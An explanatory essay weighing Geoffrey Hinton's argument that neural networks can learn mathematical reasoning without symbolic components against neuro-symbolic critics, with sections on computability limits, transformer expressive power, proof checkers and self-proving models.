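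Hinton made his fullest remarks on mathematics more recently, in Yascha Mounk's interview *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, which followed the Nobel Prize. He calls mathematics "a kind of closed world" and compares it with chess and Go. A program that plays Go against itself never runs out of training data, and an AI system could likewise make conjectures, try to prove them, and learn from the results. He gives the example of a five-year-old who believes that there is a biggest number, then corrects the belief without any new data by realising that adding one would give a bigger number.

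In February 2026 Hinton told the StarTalk podcast that a language model could derive new beliefs from its existing ones, look for contradictions and revise whatever was wrong (transcript from The Singju Post, 2026). He said symbolic researchers had always wanted this, except that the system would be "doing the reasoning using neural nets". In November 2026 he said that AI was already better at mathematics than almost all mathematicians, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) on the Chinese news site 东方财富网.

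### The argument in five premises

Hinton made these remarks on different occasions, but together they form an argument:

1. Brains reason by means of connections between neurons, not by storing strings of symbols and applying rules to them.
2. An artificial network can therefore learn to reason by changing its connection strengths.
3. Deliberate reasoning is a sequence of intuitive steps, so a network with good intuitions needs no separate machinery for reasoning.
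4. Mathematics is a closed world like Go, so a network can generate its own training data and surpass its human examples.
5. A network that can do all this gains nothing from a symbolic partner.

The last premise depends on what "partner" means. Belle finds it hard to tell what mixture of symbols and learning Hinton now favours. People use "hybrid" for at least three arrangements, and Hinton's argument applies to each differently.

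| Kind of hybrid | What the symbolic part does | Example | Hinton's argument | Belle and Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | Carries out some of the reasoning, because the programmers designed the system that way | A network suggests a step and a deduction engine works out the consequences | Excludes it as unnecessary | Count it as a hybrid |
| Tool-using | Runs when the network decides to call it | A language model writes and runs a Python program | Allows it | Count it, with a reservation |
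| Checker-trained | Scores the network's attempts during training | A network earns a reward when Lean accepts its proof | Allows it, and the comparison with Go relies on something similar | Count training with logical rules |

The final column comes from Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. They include language models that use code interpreters, and they cite a 2025 essay by Marcus, who claims in its title that the models o3 and Grok 4 "accidentally vindicated" neuro-symbolic AI. In a footnote, they call it debatable whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a program built to solve logical formulas, but they do not discuss the question further. They also list networks whose training penalises violations of a logical rule.

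Much of the public argument is therefore about what counts as a hybrid. If a language model solves a problem using a Python program, Marcus can count the result as a success for hybrids and Hinton as a success for a network that has learned to use a computer, while both agree on all the facts.

Some systems belong to more than one kind. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean both to check steps during its search and to provide rewards during training. Its success is evidence that such a combination works, but does not by itself show which use of Lean mattered more.

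### What brains show

Human mathematicians are the best evidence for Hinton's first two premises, because their brains are networks of neurons and they prove theorems. Anyone who thinks that no network of any kind could reason about mathematics has to account for this.

Belle answers that artificial networks only loosely resemble brains, that evolution may have given brains a useful structure before learning starts, and that nobody fully understands the wiring of a bird's brain, let alone a person's. Hinton accepts part of this. He told Mounk that nobody knows how the brain determines whether to strengthen or weaken a connection, and that this may be the most important question in neuroscience.

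He also gives numbers that make the comparison between brains and language models less direct. A brain has about 100 trillion connections and lives for roughly two billion seconds, or about 50,000 connections for every second of experience. The largest language models have about one trillion connections and learn from trillions of examples, so they have more examples than connections. Hinton concludes that the two are solving different problems and may need different learning methods. If so, the fact that brains learn to reason does not guarantee that current training methods will produce the same ability. Evidence that they do has to come from the networks' performance.

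Belle's second objection draws on an old comparison with flight. Engineers built aeroplanes by understanding aerodynamics, not by copying feathers. Similarly, people developed number theory and built calculating machines while knowing almost nothing about neurons. Building artificial brains that could calculate their taxes would have taken a long time. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the success of brains that brain-like machines are the best reasoners, since a pocket calculator multiplies large numbers faster and more accurately than a person does.

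Belle goes too far in adding that supporters of symbolic AI never explicitly claimed that minds contain symbols. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built Logic Theorist, proposed that symbol manipulation provides the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". If symbol manipulation is necessary for intelligence, intelligent people must be doing it. Hinton's point about crows is a fair reply to that claim, provided the crows are not manipulating symbols in some form that nobody has noticed.

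The first premise also leaves out the tools mathematicians use. Crows do not write proofs, and people who write them rely on notation, paper and techniques that took centuries to develop. Without any of these, a brain does mathematics poorly.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematic thought

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published the classic argument against premises like Hinton's second. They began by observing that human thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", without having to learn it separately as a tourist might learn a phrase from a phrase book.

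They explained this by saying that the mind represents John, Mary and loving separately and combines them according to a structure, so it can also combine them in another order. Symbolic systems work this way by design, but a neural network does not have to. One could train a network that responds correctly to "John loves Mary" but cannot respond to "Mary loves John."

The argument ends in a dilemma for connectionists. If their networks lack representations with this kind of structure, connectionists cannot explain why human thought is systematic. If the networks have them, they are just one way of building a symbolic system, as a silicon computer is one way of running a program, and the symbolic theory, not the network, explains the reasoning.

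Mathematics seems to be an ideal case for Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The proof that two odd numbers have an even sum works equally well with the letters m and n or p and q. A student who could follow it with one pair of letters but not the other would not have understood it. Belle and Marcus make a similar point when they list the substitution of variables, symmetry and transitivity as hallmarks of logical reasoning. They argue that language models may do well on familiar problems and fail on slight variations, and conclude that a separate logical solver is "unavoidable".

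The cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen defends the connectionist side in Infinite Faculty's 2026 essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*. He argues that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed. Adults taught something new in a study may agree with the systematic answer only 70–90% of the time. Language is also only partly regular, as the English past tense shows, and networks can learn both the rule and its exceptions.

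Human error does not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn outright, because they were describing what people can understand. A person who can understand a sentence may still misread it when tired, just as a computer running a perfectly systematic program can give wrong answers if it runs out of memory. But the errors weaken the inference from human thought to built-in symbols. If people apply rules imperfectly and get better with practice, a system that learns approximate rules explains this at least as well as one that starts with exact rules.

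Hinton's drawing network falls on the other side of the dilemma because it used connection strengths to implement a stack, the standard device for recursion in symbolic programs. Fodor and Pylyshyn could have called it a symbolic system made of unusual parts. Hinton could accept this without giving up anything that matters to an engineer. The dilemma concerns only whether somebody could describe the network in symbolic terms, which is a separate question from whether the network needs a symbolic partner.

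In their 2022 essay *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun argue that both sides accept that intelligent systems manipulate symbols, but disagree about whether programmers have to build in this ability from the start or a system can learn it. That engineering question is a better one for mathematics than whether networks are "really" symbolic. It also makes Belle and Marcus's word "unavoidable" look too strong. Failures on variations of familiar problems show that particular networks had not learned to treat variables properly, but leave open whether another network could.

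### Reasoning as a chain of intuitions

Hinton's third premise uses the distinction, popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, between fast intuition and slow, deliberate reasoning. Hinton says that symbolic researchers started with the wrong kind of thought, because they tried to reproduce deliberate reasoning before anyone knew how to reproduce perception and analogy, which animals have too.

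To show that some thinking is not logical at all, Hinton asks people to choose between two absurd claims: that all cats are female and all dogs are male, or the reverse. He reports that most men in his culture immediately find the first more natural, and that women are less sure. No premises lead to this answer. His explanation is that, at least for those who give it, the pattern of features for "cat" is more like the pattern for "woman" than the one for "man".

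Belle would object to the assumption that logic deals only in strict truth and falsehood. Fuzzy logics allow degrees of truth, probabilistic logics attach probabilities to statements, and other systems withdraw a conclusion when an exception turns up. A logician could write down that cats are 0.6 similar to women. This is a good answer to the charge that logic cannot express such judgements, but it does not explain where they come from. Someone would have to supply the 0.6, whereas a network can learn it from examples.

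The difficult part of the premise is the step from single intuitions to long arguments. Lampinen traces an account of this step to a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the 1986 book that made connectionism popular. According to that chapter, people are good at recognising patterns but not naturally good at logic, so they write symbols down and break a hard problem into parts simple enough to see at a glance. With practice, they can do some of these parts in their heads.

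The proof about odd numbers fits this account. Few people can see directly that (2j + 1) + (2k + 1) is even, but most can see that the two 1s make 2, and then that every term in 2j + 2k + 2 has a factor of 2. Writing each result on paper keeps it available for the next step, and a chain of thought does the same for a language model.

Hinton accepts that this kind of reasoning can go wrong. On StarTalk, he described a nonsense problem that asks the age of a captain whose boat is carrying 35 sheep. Many children of ten or eleven answer 35, because it is the only number given and a plausible age. Language models can make similar mistakes, which in Hinton's view makes them more like people.

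It is also the main reason for pairing a network with a symbolic system. Suppose each step in an argument has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent. An argument of 100 steps then has a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of containing no errors. A mathematician or a network can improve on this by rechecking the argument, but both are likely to overlook the same mistake twice. A proof checker applies its rules as accurately at step 100 as at step 1.

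Belle and Marcus also use Kahneman's division. They cite Google DeepMind's description of AlphaGeometry, an early system for olympiad geometry, as combining a language model that provides quick ideas with a symbolic engine that makes the deliberate deductions. Both camps therefore agree that mathematics needs intuition and careful steps. Hinton's account explains how a network could do both, but not why it should when a more reliable program is available for the careful part.

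### Who judges the moves?

Hinton's comparison with Go is the most specific part of his case, and it depends on how Go programs train. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, needs one kind of intuition to judge how good a position is and another to suggest promising moves. Hinton describes these as the work of two networks. The program plays against itself and explores what would follow from each suggested move. If a move that looked good keeps leading to defeat, training adjusts the connection strengths so that the move looks worse next time. Hinton compares this exploration to conscious reasoning, and its results correct the program's intuitions.

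This example does not fit easily into an argument against hybrids. The exploration follows an explicit search procedure that programmers wrote, and for that reason Marcus has long described AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as a hybrid. Programmers also had to write the rules of Go into ordinary software that determines which moves are legal, removes captured stones and counts the final score. This software is a small symbolic system because it applies explicit rules to discrete positions.

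A later DeepMind program, MuZero, looked ahead using a model of the game that it had learned, instead of programmed rules, and it still matched AlphaZero at Go. Although MuZero could learn to predict the results of applying the rules, its training still required an ordinary program to apply them to the actual games and determine who had won.

Several current systems use Lean, a proof checker, to check a network's mathematical proofs during training. Lean is symbolic by this field's definitions, so Marcus can fairly point out that these networks were trained with a symbolic component. But while Lean can show that a proof fails, it doesn't supply ideas for the proof, such as which lemma to try instead. Similarly, the rules of Go determine who wins a game, but they don't explain why AlphaZero plays well.

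Three differences weaken the comparison between Go and mathematics. A Go board has 361 points, so a player never has more than a few hundred moves to consider, whereas a mathematician can introduce any of infinitely many definitions or intermediate claims. Every game of Go also ends, usually with a winner, but a failed search for a proof may mean that the conjecture is false or only that the search was too short. Finally, mathematics aims at more than proving theorems, while the whole aim of Go is to win. A program rewarded for every proof could earn endless rewards by proving trivial theorems, so people would still have to choose the conjectures or design a way for the system to choose them.

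The approach may still work, because a program can practise on problems that people have already chosen, and it can try to prove both a statement and its negation. But "closed world" describes only the checking of proofs, not how mathematicians decide what to prove.

Hinton's example of the five-year-old suggests a way to do without a symbolic judge. The child notices a contradiction and revises a belief without an outside program. Suppose a network believes that two odd numbers have an odd sum, that 3 and 5 are odd, and that 3 + 5 is even. It could discover that these beliefs conflict, but the conflict alone would not show which one is wrong. Hinton recognises this and says the system would have to change a premise, the conclusion or its way of reasoning. A network could also make its beliefs consistent by changing the true ones, which would leave it worse off.

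A standard technique from hybrid research shows the same problem in numbers. Belle discusses it in reply to a remark by LeCun that logic is difficult to reconcile with the gradual adjustments by which networks learn. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a "semantic loss", which measures how far a network's outputs are from obeying a logical rule. Say that a network gives a probability of 0.7 to "n is odd" and 0.4 to "n is even". The rule is that exactly one of these is true. If one treats the two outputs as independent, the probability that the rule holds is

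0.7 × (1 − 0.4) + (1 − 0.7) × 0.4 = 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54.

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of this number, about 0.62. If training moves the outputs to 0.9 and 0.1, the probability rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to about 0.20. Because the loss changes smoothly with the outputs, the usual training procedure can reduce it. This answers LeCun's objection, at least for rules simple enough to calculate with.

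But outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same loss as 0.9 and 0.1. The rule rewards the network for consistency, whether or not n is odd. Belle and Marcus also admit that a network may break such a rule after training. A proof checker is stricter in both respects, since it rejects every proof that breaks a rule and starts from axioms that the network cannot change.

A second network can also judge proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained with rewards from a language model that had itself been trained to grade proofs written in ordinary prose. Lampinen mentions DeepSeekMath-V2 as an example of a model that learns with the help of external symbols, but this method is closer to Hinton's picture than to a hybrid. However, the grading network may accept a persuasive mistake, and the network it grades will then learn to make such mistakes. Mathematics therefore does not strictly require a symbolic judge,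 but a symbolic judge is less likely to accept a wrong proof.

### Whether a symbolic part still helps

Hinton's strongest objection to symbolic AI is about efficiency. He told Galanos that John McCarthy and others believed they could do everything symbolically because symbolic programs can compute anything computable, and that this ignored how long the computation would take. If a prover has ten possible steps at each point, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps. Hinton's remedy is to represent things by many shared features, as in the family-tree network, so that what a system learns about one case also applies to similar ones.

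Belle and Marcus agree with the diagnosis. They point out that even a 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white picture has 2²⁵⁶ possible versions, far too many to describe one at a time in logic, and they doubt that a system built purely from expert rules will succeed. The number of possibilities is a good argument against a symbolic system working alone, but not against a hybrid in which a network chooses the promising steps and a symbolic program carries them out.

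The petrol-engine comparison adds little, because it assumes what it is meant to show. Money spent on symbolic methods is money spent on an outdated technology if networks will eventually do everything better, but not if the two have different strengths. Even with cars, the existence of electric motors has not settled whether drivers should buy hybrids, and some do.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offers a better historical argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers tried to build in human knowledge. This helped for a while, but general methods that could use growing computer power eventually did better. A mathematician who writes rules for how a prover should attack each type of problem should expect the same result.

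But Sutton names both learning and search as methods that benefit from more computing power. The chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search over positions, with explicit rules, and Sutton counts it as a success for general methods. Hinton, by contrast, told StarTalk that it won "in a very boring way", without good intuitions. Sutton's warning is therefore against building in human expertise about particular problems, and it doesn't apply to a proof checker, which contains no such expertise.

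Lampinen has more direct evidence. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system that worked in Lean reached the silver-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but it needed people to translate the problems into Lean. The following year a DeepMind system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold. Lampinen concludes that removing the strict symbolic structure improved performance. The two results show that built-in symbols were not necessary for a gold-medal score. They are weaker evidence that removing the symbols caused the improvement, because the problems were different and the underlying language model had another year of development.

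Lampinen sees equations, programs and proof checkers as tools that an intelligent system learns to use, as people do, and he does not want mathematicians or networks to give up symbols. Language models may well have written programs while working on the open problems they solved in 2026. He argues that this does not change where the intelligence lies, just as nobody credits a mathematician's theorem to the computer algebra program they used. He quotes the Fields medalist Paul Cohen, who wrote that to think productively one must "forget that all proofs are eventually transcribed in this formal language".

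This answer is reasonable on the question of which part has the ideas, but less satisfactory on which system works best. If a mathematician with a computer proves more theorems than the mathematician alone, the computer is useful, however much credit it deserves. Hinton's fifth premise is that a network gains nothing from a symbolic partner, but Lampinen himself thinks the tools are often very useful.

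Belle and Marcus's case for hybrids has weak points too. They describe the mathematical reasoning of language models as brittle and unreliable, citing planning tests from 2022 and two studies from 2025, but later models have made that evidence out of date. They also describe neuro-symbolic AI as a "broad church" that includes robots with a logical control layer, chatbots that look up the distance from Chicago to Tokyo in Wolfram Alpha, and, in spirit, the protein-folding program AlphaFold, because its design includes geometrical constraints. This category is so wide that almost any successful system will count as support for hybrids, so the claim that they are the way forward rules out very little.

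Their best argument is that a low average error rate does not show that a particular proof is correct. More training can make a network's invalid steps rarer, but an independent checker gives much better grounds for confidence in any one proof. Nothing in Hinton's argument rebuts this, though he may not need a rebuttal. His claim is about how a system can find proofs, and a mathematician can accept it and still check every proof in Lean.

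### What AI researchers think

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey with 475 respondents. *Nature* reported that 84% of those who answered thought neural networks alone would not be enough to achieve artificial general intelligence, defined in the survey as matching or exceeding human performance across the full range of cognitive tasks. About three-quarters thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to achieve it.

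Hinton is clearly in the minority by this measure, but the survey is only loosely relevant to mathematics. A researcher could expect networks to master proofs and still doubt that they will master every cognitive task. The respondents were self-selected, mostly academics, and answered before AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the olympiad or solved long-standing open problems. The word "alone" is also ambiguous, since a respondent who expects language models to succeed by writing and running their own programs could reasonably have answered either way.

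## What theorems about computation show

Mathematicians have proved some limits on reasoning machines. The oldest come from work that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published in 1936. Their results imply that no program can always determine correctly whether the standard axioms of arithmetic prove a given statement about whole numbers. More recent theorems concern transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, and how much they gain by writing out intermediate steps.

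### Why no program can decide what is provable

The proof starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose someone had written a program called Halts that always answers this correctly, for any program and any input. A programmer could then use it to write another program:

```
Contrary(P):
    if Halts(P, P) answers "stops":          run for ever
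    if Halts(P, P) answers "runs for ever":  stop
```

Contrary takes the text of a program P, uses Halts to determine whether P would stop when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. When Contrary is given its own text, it runs for ever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will run for ever. Halts is wrong either way, so no program like Halts can exist.

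But a program that decided provability would make Halts possible:

1. Take any program and any input, and write "this program stops on this input" as a statement about whole numbers. The record of a finished run is a finite list of symbols, and a single number can encode such a list. The statement therefore becomes "there is a number that encodes a complete run ending in a stop".
2. If the program does stop, the axioms prove the statement. The proof supplies the number and checks each step of the run by ordinary arithmetic.
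3. If the program never stops, the statement is false. The axioms prove only true statements, so they do not prove this one.
4. The statement is therefore provable exactly when the program stops, and a program that decided provability would also solve the halting problem.

For example, a program might start from 3, apply the Collatz recipe repeatedly, and stop when it reaches 1. Its run is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, and the proof that it stops consists of this list and seven small calculations.

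The argument assumes that the axioms prove only true statements, though a longer version assumes only that they do not contradict one another. The argument also rules out PYTHIAGORA, the imaginary machine that identifies true mathematical claims, because the statement that a program stops is true exactly when the program stops.

A program can confirm that a statement is provable, but it cannot always confirm that a statement is unprovable. It can generate every possible text in order of length, check whether each one is a proof of the statement, and stop when it finds one. This search eventually succeeds if the statement is provable. Otherwise it never ends, and an observer may be unable to tell whether the statement is unprovable or just has a very long proof. If every statement had a proof or a disproof, a program could decide provability by searching for both at once, because the search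 would always finish. Since no program can decide provability, some statements have neither, which is Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

These results still leave a lot of room for useful programs. A program may decline to answer some questions. One that always answers must make infinitely many mistakes, since programmers could fix a finite number with a list of exceptions, but the mistakes might all concern statements that mathematicians never ask about. In some parts of mathematics, a program can decide every statement. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger published a procedure that does this for statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication, such as the statement that the sum of two odd numbers is even.

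Neural networks face the same limit as symbolic systems, because a trained network is also a program. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe how a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, can carry out all of a transformer's calculations. If a transformer could decide provability, a Turing machine could too, which Turing proved impossible. Neither more training data nor a symbolic partner would remove this limit. Choosing words at random would not remove it either, because an ordinary program could add up the probabilities of all the texts the network might write and give the likelier answer.

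Checking a given proof is much easier than finding one. A formal proof has a finite number of lines, and a checker only has to compare each line with the rules. If every line names the earlier lines it uses, a proof of 1,000 lines takes 1,000 comparisons. Finding a proof is harder partly because no program can calculate from a statement how long its shortest proof might be. If one could, another program could check every text up to that length and decide whether the statement is provable.

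### What a transformer can compute

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other positions in the text into each list, and a further calculation updates each list separately. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that a layer works on all the positions in parallel, so a transformer resembles an electronic circuit of fixed depth. A longer input makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

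Merrill and Sabharwal had shown earlier that a transformer that answers without writing any steps can solve only problems in a fairly small class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using "and", "or", "not" and majority gates, where the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. (A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.) TC⁰ includes adding and multiplying long numbers, but complexity theorists believe that it excludes many tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

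A standard example is tracking the order of five cups as somebody swaps them. If the cups start in the order 12345, swapping the first two gives 21345, then swapping the second and third gives 23145. A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot give the correct final order for arbitrarily long lists of swaps. But the task becomes easy if the transformer writes down the order after every swap, because each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap.

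Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much such writing helps. In this table, n is the number of tokens in the input.

| Number of written steps | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory (about log n) |
| About n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups, and some harder ones |
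| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

Polynomial time means that the number of steps a computer needs grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The result in the last row comes from two bounds, which *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) also starts from. If a Turing machine can do a computation in t steps, some transformer can do it in about t written steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce a transformer's t written steps in about n² + t² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The squares arise because the calculation for each new token uses all the tokens before it.

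A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by using one token for each step. Each token records the symbol written, the direction of the next move and the machine's new internal state. The transformer adds up the past moves to find which cell the machine has reached, then retrieves the most recent token that wrote to that cell, so it never stores the whole tape.

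This retrieval needs an exact match between cell numbers. For cells q and k, the construction in effect calculates the score

(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)),

which equals 1 only when q = k. Cells 2 and 3 have a score of 7/√50, or about 0.99. Cells 100 and 101 have a score of about 0.999999995, which is very hard to distinguish from a perfect match.

The proof therefore needs some idealised assumptions. The precision of the transformer's numbers has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. Attention has to go entirely to the positions with the highest score, however narrow their lead, whereas practical models use a smoother rule that also gives some weight to the others. The proof also makes technical assumptions about which positions a token can draw on and how the network rescales its numbers. The limits on what transformers can do hold without the special assumptions about attention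 and rescaling. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a separate result by Li and colleagues, in which writing intermediate steps also adds power to networks whose precision stays fixed.

Practical models also have a limited context window, the amount of text they can process at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. If a problem of n tokens needed n² written steps, a 1,000-token problem would take a million steps, too many to fit in that window.

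The theorem about polynomial time is encouraging for Hinton's position. Checking a proof line by line takes polynomial time, so some transformer could do it by writing out enough steps, without a separate proof checker. Finding proofs is probably harder. In standard systems, deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most complexity theorists doubt that such problems can all be solved in polynomial time. If they are right, no transformer limited to polynomially many steps can find a proof for every statement that has a fairly short one, and neither can any symbolic program limited to polynomial time.

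The theorem also concerns only which connection strengths exist. Merrill and Sabharwal designed theirs, much as Hinton specified every part of his drawing network in 1973. They warn that their positive results do not directly imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. Training uses a finite number of examples, and many networks fit the same ones. Two networks might both follow every list of 20 swaps in the training data and then disagree about a list of 200, because only one has learned the general rule. The negative results do apply to learning, because no training procedure can find connection strengths that solve a problem if none exist.

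### A proof of 200 steps

Even a network that has learned the right rules can slip. An argument of 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, has about a 37% chance of containing no errors. For a proof of 200 steps, the chance falls to

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134, or about 13%.

A proof checker makes this much less of a problem, because the network can keep writing new proofs until the checker accepts one. With a success rate of 0.134, it needs 1/0.134, or about 7.5, attempts on average, and 21 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one correct proof. Without a checker, 21 attempts would probably still include a correct proof, but the user would not know which one.

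Starting again after every invalid step is impractical for long proofs. If each step has a 99% chance of being valid, a 2,000-step proof takes an average of more than 500 million attempts. Checking each step as the network writes it and repeating only the steps that fail takes far less computation, with an average of 2,000/0.99, or about 2,020, attempts at single steps. This calculation counts only invalid steps as failures, but a checker will also accept valid steps that do not help to complete the proof.

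The assumption that errors are independent is unrealistic. A language model can correct a mistake a few lines after making it. Some problems are also harder than others, so errors cluster in the harder ones. The table below uses invented figures to show how corrections and clustering affect a proof of 200 steps. In every row, an average of 99% of steps are right before any corrections.

| Assumption | Chance that one attempt is correct | Average attempts needed |
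|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 13% | 7.5 |
| The model finds and fixes 80% of its errors | 67% | 1.5 |
| Half of the problems produce no errors, and the other half produce errors in 2% of steps | 51% | 29 |

Repair helps a great deal because it reduces the error rate per step from 1% to 0.2%, and the benefit compounds over 200 steps. This assumes that the model does not also introduce errors into correct steps. When errors are clustered, a single attempt is more likely to succeed than when they are independent, but the average number of attempts rises to 29 because the hard problems need about 57 each. In the worst case, a model applies a definition wrongly in the same way every time, so no number of attempts will produce a correct proof.

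The 13% figure also depends on what counts as a step. Grouping the 200 steps into 20 larger ones, while still assuming 99% accuracy per step, gives a success rate of 82%. The calculation is a good reason to check long arguments, but it cannot show that neural networks are incapable of them.

### Models trained to prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to prove to a separate program, called the verifier, that each of its answers is right. People write the verifier by hand, and it has to run quickly. Depending on the problem, it might read a single proof or send the model a series of queries before accepting or rejecting the answer.

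The verifier has to meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** for every input, there is some way to convince the verifier of the correct answer.
- **Soundness:** for every input and every wrong answer, the chance of convincing the verifier is at most a small number s. This holds against any opponent, even one that has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the verifier works.

A model is β-self-proving if, on an input chosen at random from a specified distribution, it produces an answer and convinces the verifier with probability at least β. Its answers are then right with probability at least β − s.

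The two conditions on the verifier hold for every input, whereas β is an average. A self-proving model may fail to prove its answer to a particular question, but the verifier will almost certainly reject a wrong answer. A user can therefore check each answer and try again if the verifier rejects it, which an ordinary accuracy score does not allow.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159 it is 53. To prove this, the model supplies two more whole numbers, here 1 and −1, and the verifier confirms that

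1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53

and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. This is enough because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides every sum of their multiples, including 53, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. A model that claimed the answer was 51 would fail because 51 does not divide 212. If it claimed 1, which does divide both, it would have to write 1 as a sum of multiples of 212 and 159. All such sums are multiples of 53, so it could not. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer, which means that s is zero.

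The researchers trained small transformers, with 6.3 million connection strengths, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None attempted |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

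The network trained on answers and proofs gave the right answer without a valid proof for 38.5% of the pairs. It was slightly more accurate than the best prover in the table but much worse at proving its answers, which a reader could not tell from accuracy alone.

The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder. For 46 and 39, the successive remainders are 7, 4, 3 and 1, so the greatest common divisor is 1, and the proof is that −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1. Including the first few steps of such calculations in the training examples raised the rate of accepted proofs to 96%, in runs that took about 75 minutes each. The single reinforcement learning run took more than a month.

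The gain from intermediate steps illustrates why expressive power is a poor guide to what a network will learn. The networks had the same design, but what they learned depended heavily on how the training examples presented the proofs. They also learned to do more than copy the steps they saw. Whatever the limit on the number of steps in the training examples, the networks proved more answers than they could have by handling only pairs of numbers for which Euclid's algorithm finishes within that limit.

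The experiment was small, and a short symbolic program solves the same problem perfectly. Each new type of problem also needs its own verifier and its own trained model. But the definition applies much more broadly. Lean can serve as the verifier for a model that writes formal proofs, and Amit and colleagues regard existing models that prove theorems in Lean as special cases. The guarantee covers every theorem the model proves, but not the answer "this statement has no proof". No verifier that checks a single finite proof can be sound and complete for all such answers, because searching for both kinds of proof at once would then decide provability, which no algorithm can do. The guarantee also comes from a program that people wrote, so it strengthens the case for checking networks with symbolic systems more than the case for networks alone.

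### A claim that learning from data cannot be enough

Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) make a much stronger claim against learned reasoning in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*. They study syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about three terms, such as "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". Of the 256 forms, 24 are valid. They count a network as reasoning at the symbolic level only if it recognises every valid form and can construct a counterexample to every invalid one.

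They criticize learning from examples, which is central to Hinton's position, rather than neural networks as such. Their own Sphere Neural Networks solve syllogisms without any training data, by trying to arrange spheres inside, across or apart from one another to match the statements. They offer two arguments and some experiments against learning from examples, but no formal theorem that it must fail.

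One argument is about how language models choose words. The premises "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all A are C and, if there are any A's, that some A are C. A model filling the gap in "___ A are C" divides a total probability of 1 between "all" and "some", so it cannot give 100% to both. But the probability of a word is different from the probability that a conclusion follows. If a user asks about each conclusion separately, the model can answer "valid" both times with a probability close to 1. It can also write both conclusions, one after the other.

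The other argument is that training a network to go directly from premises to conclusion creates conflicting aims. Recognising objects often requires filling in hidden parts, whereas a deduction must not add anything to the premises. The example is Euler Net, an image-processing network that receives each premise as a picture of two coloured circles. When given pictures containing only green circles, it sometimes output that the blue circle contained the red one. This failure does not show that every trained network must fail in the same way. Even a fixed network can store the answers for 256 forms, so expressive power is not the obstacle either.

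Dong and colleagues tested two language models, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano, on all 256 forms, using four styles of wording. GPT-5's decisions were right 98.0% to 100% of the time, depending on the wording, but its decision and explanation were both right only 90.2% to 93.4% of the time. When long random strings replaced ordinary words, it got all 256 decisions right but gave 25 wrong explanations.

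This is good evidence that a correct verdict can come with a bad argument. Dong and colleagues also claim that training cannot fix the problem, because training stops once accuracy reaches 100%. Their worry would be reasonable if training could reward only the final answer, but in Amit and colleagues' experiment, training on proofs and their intermediate steps greatly increased the number of valid proofs while accuracy hardly changed.

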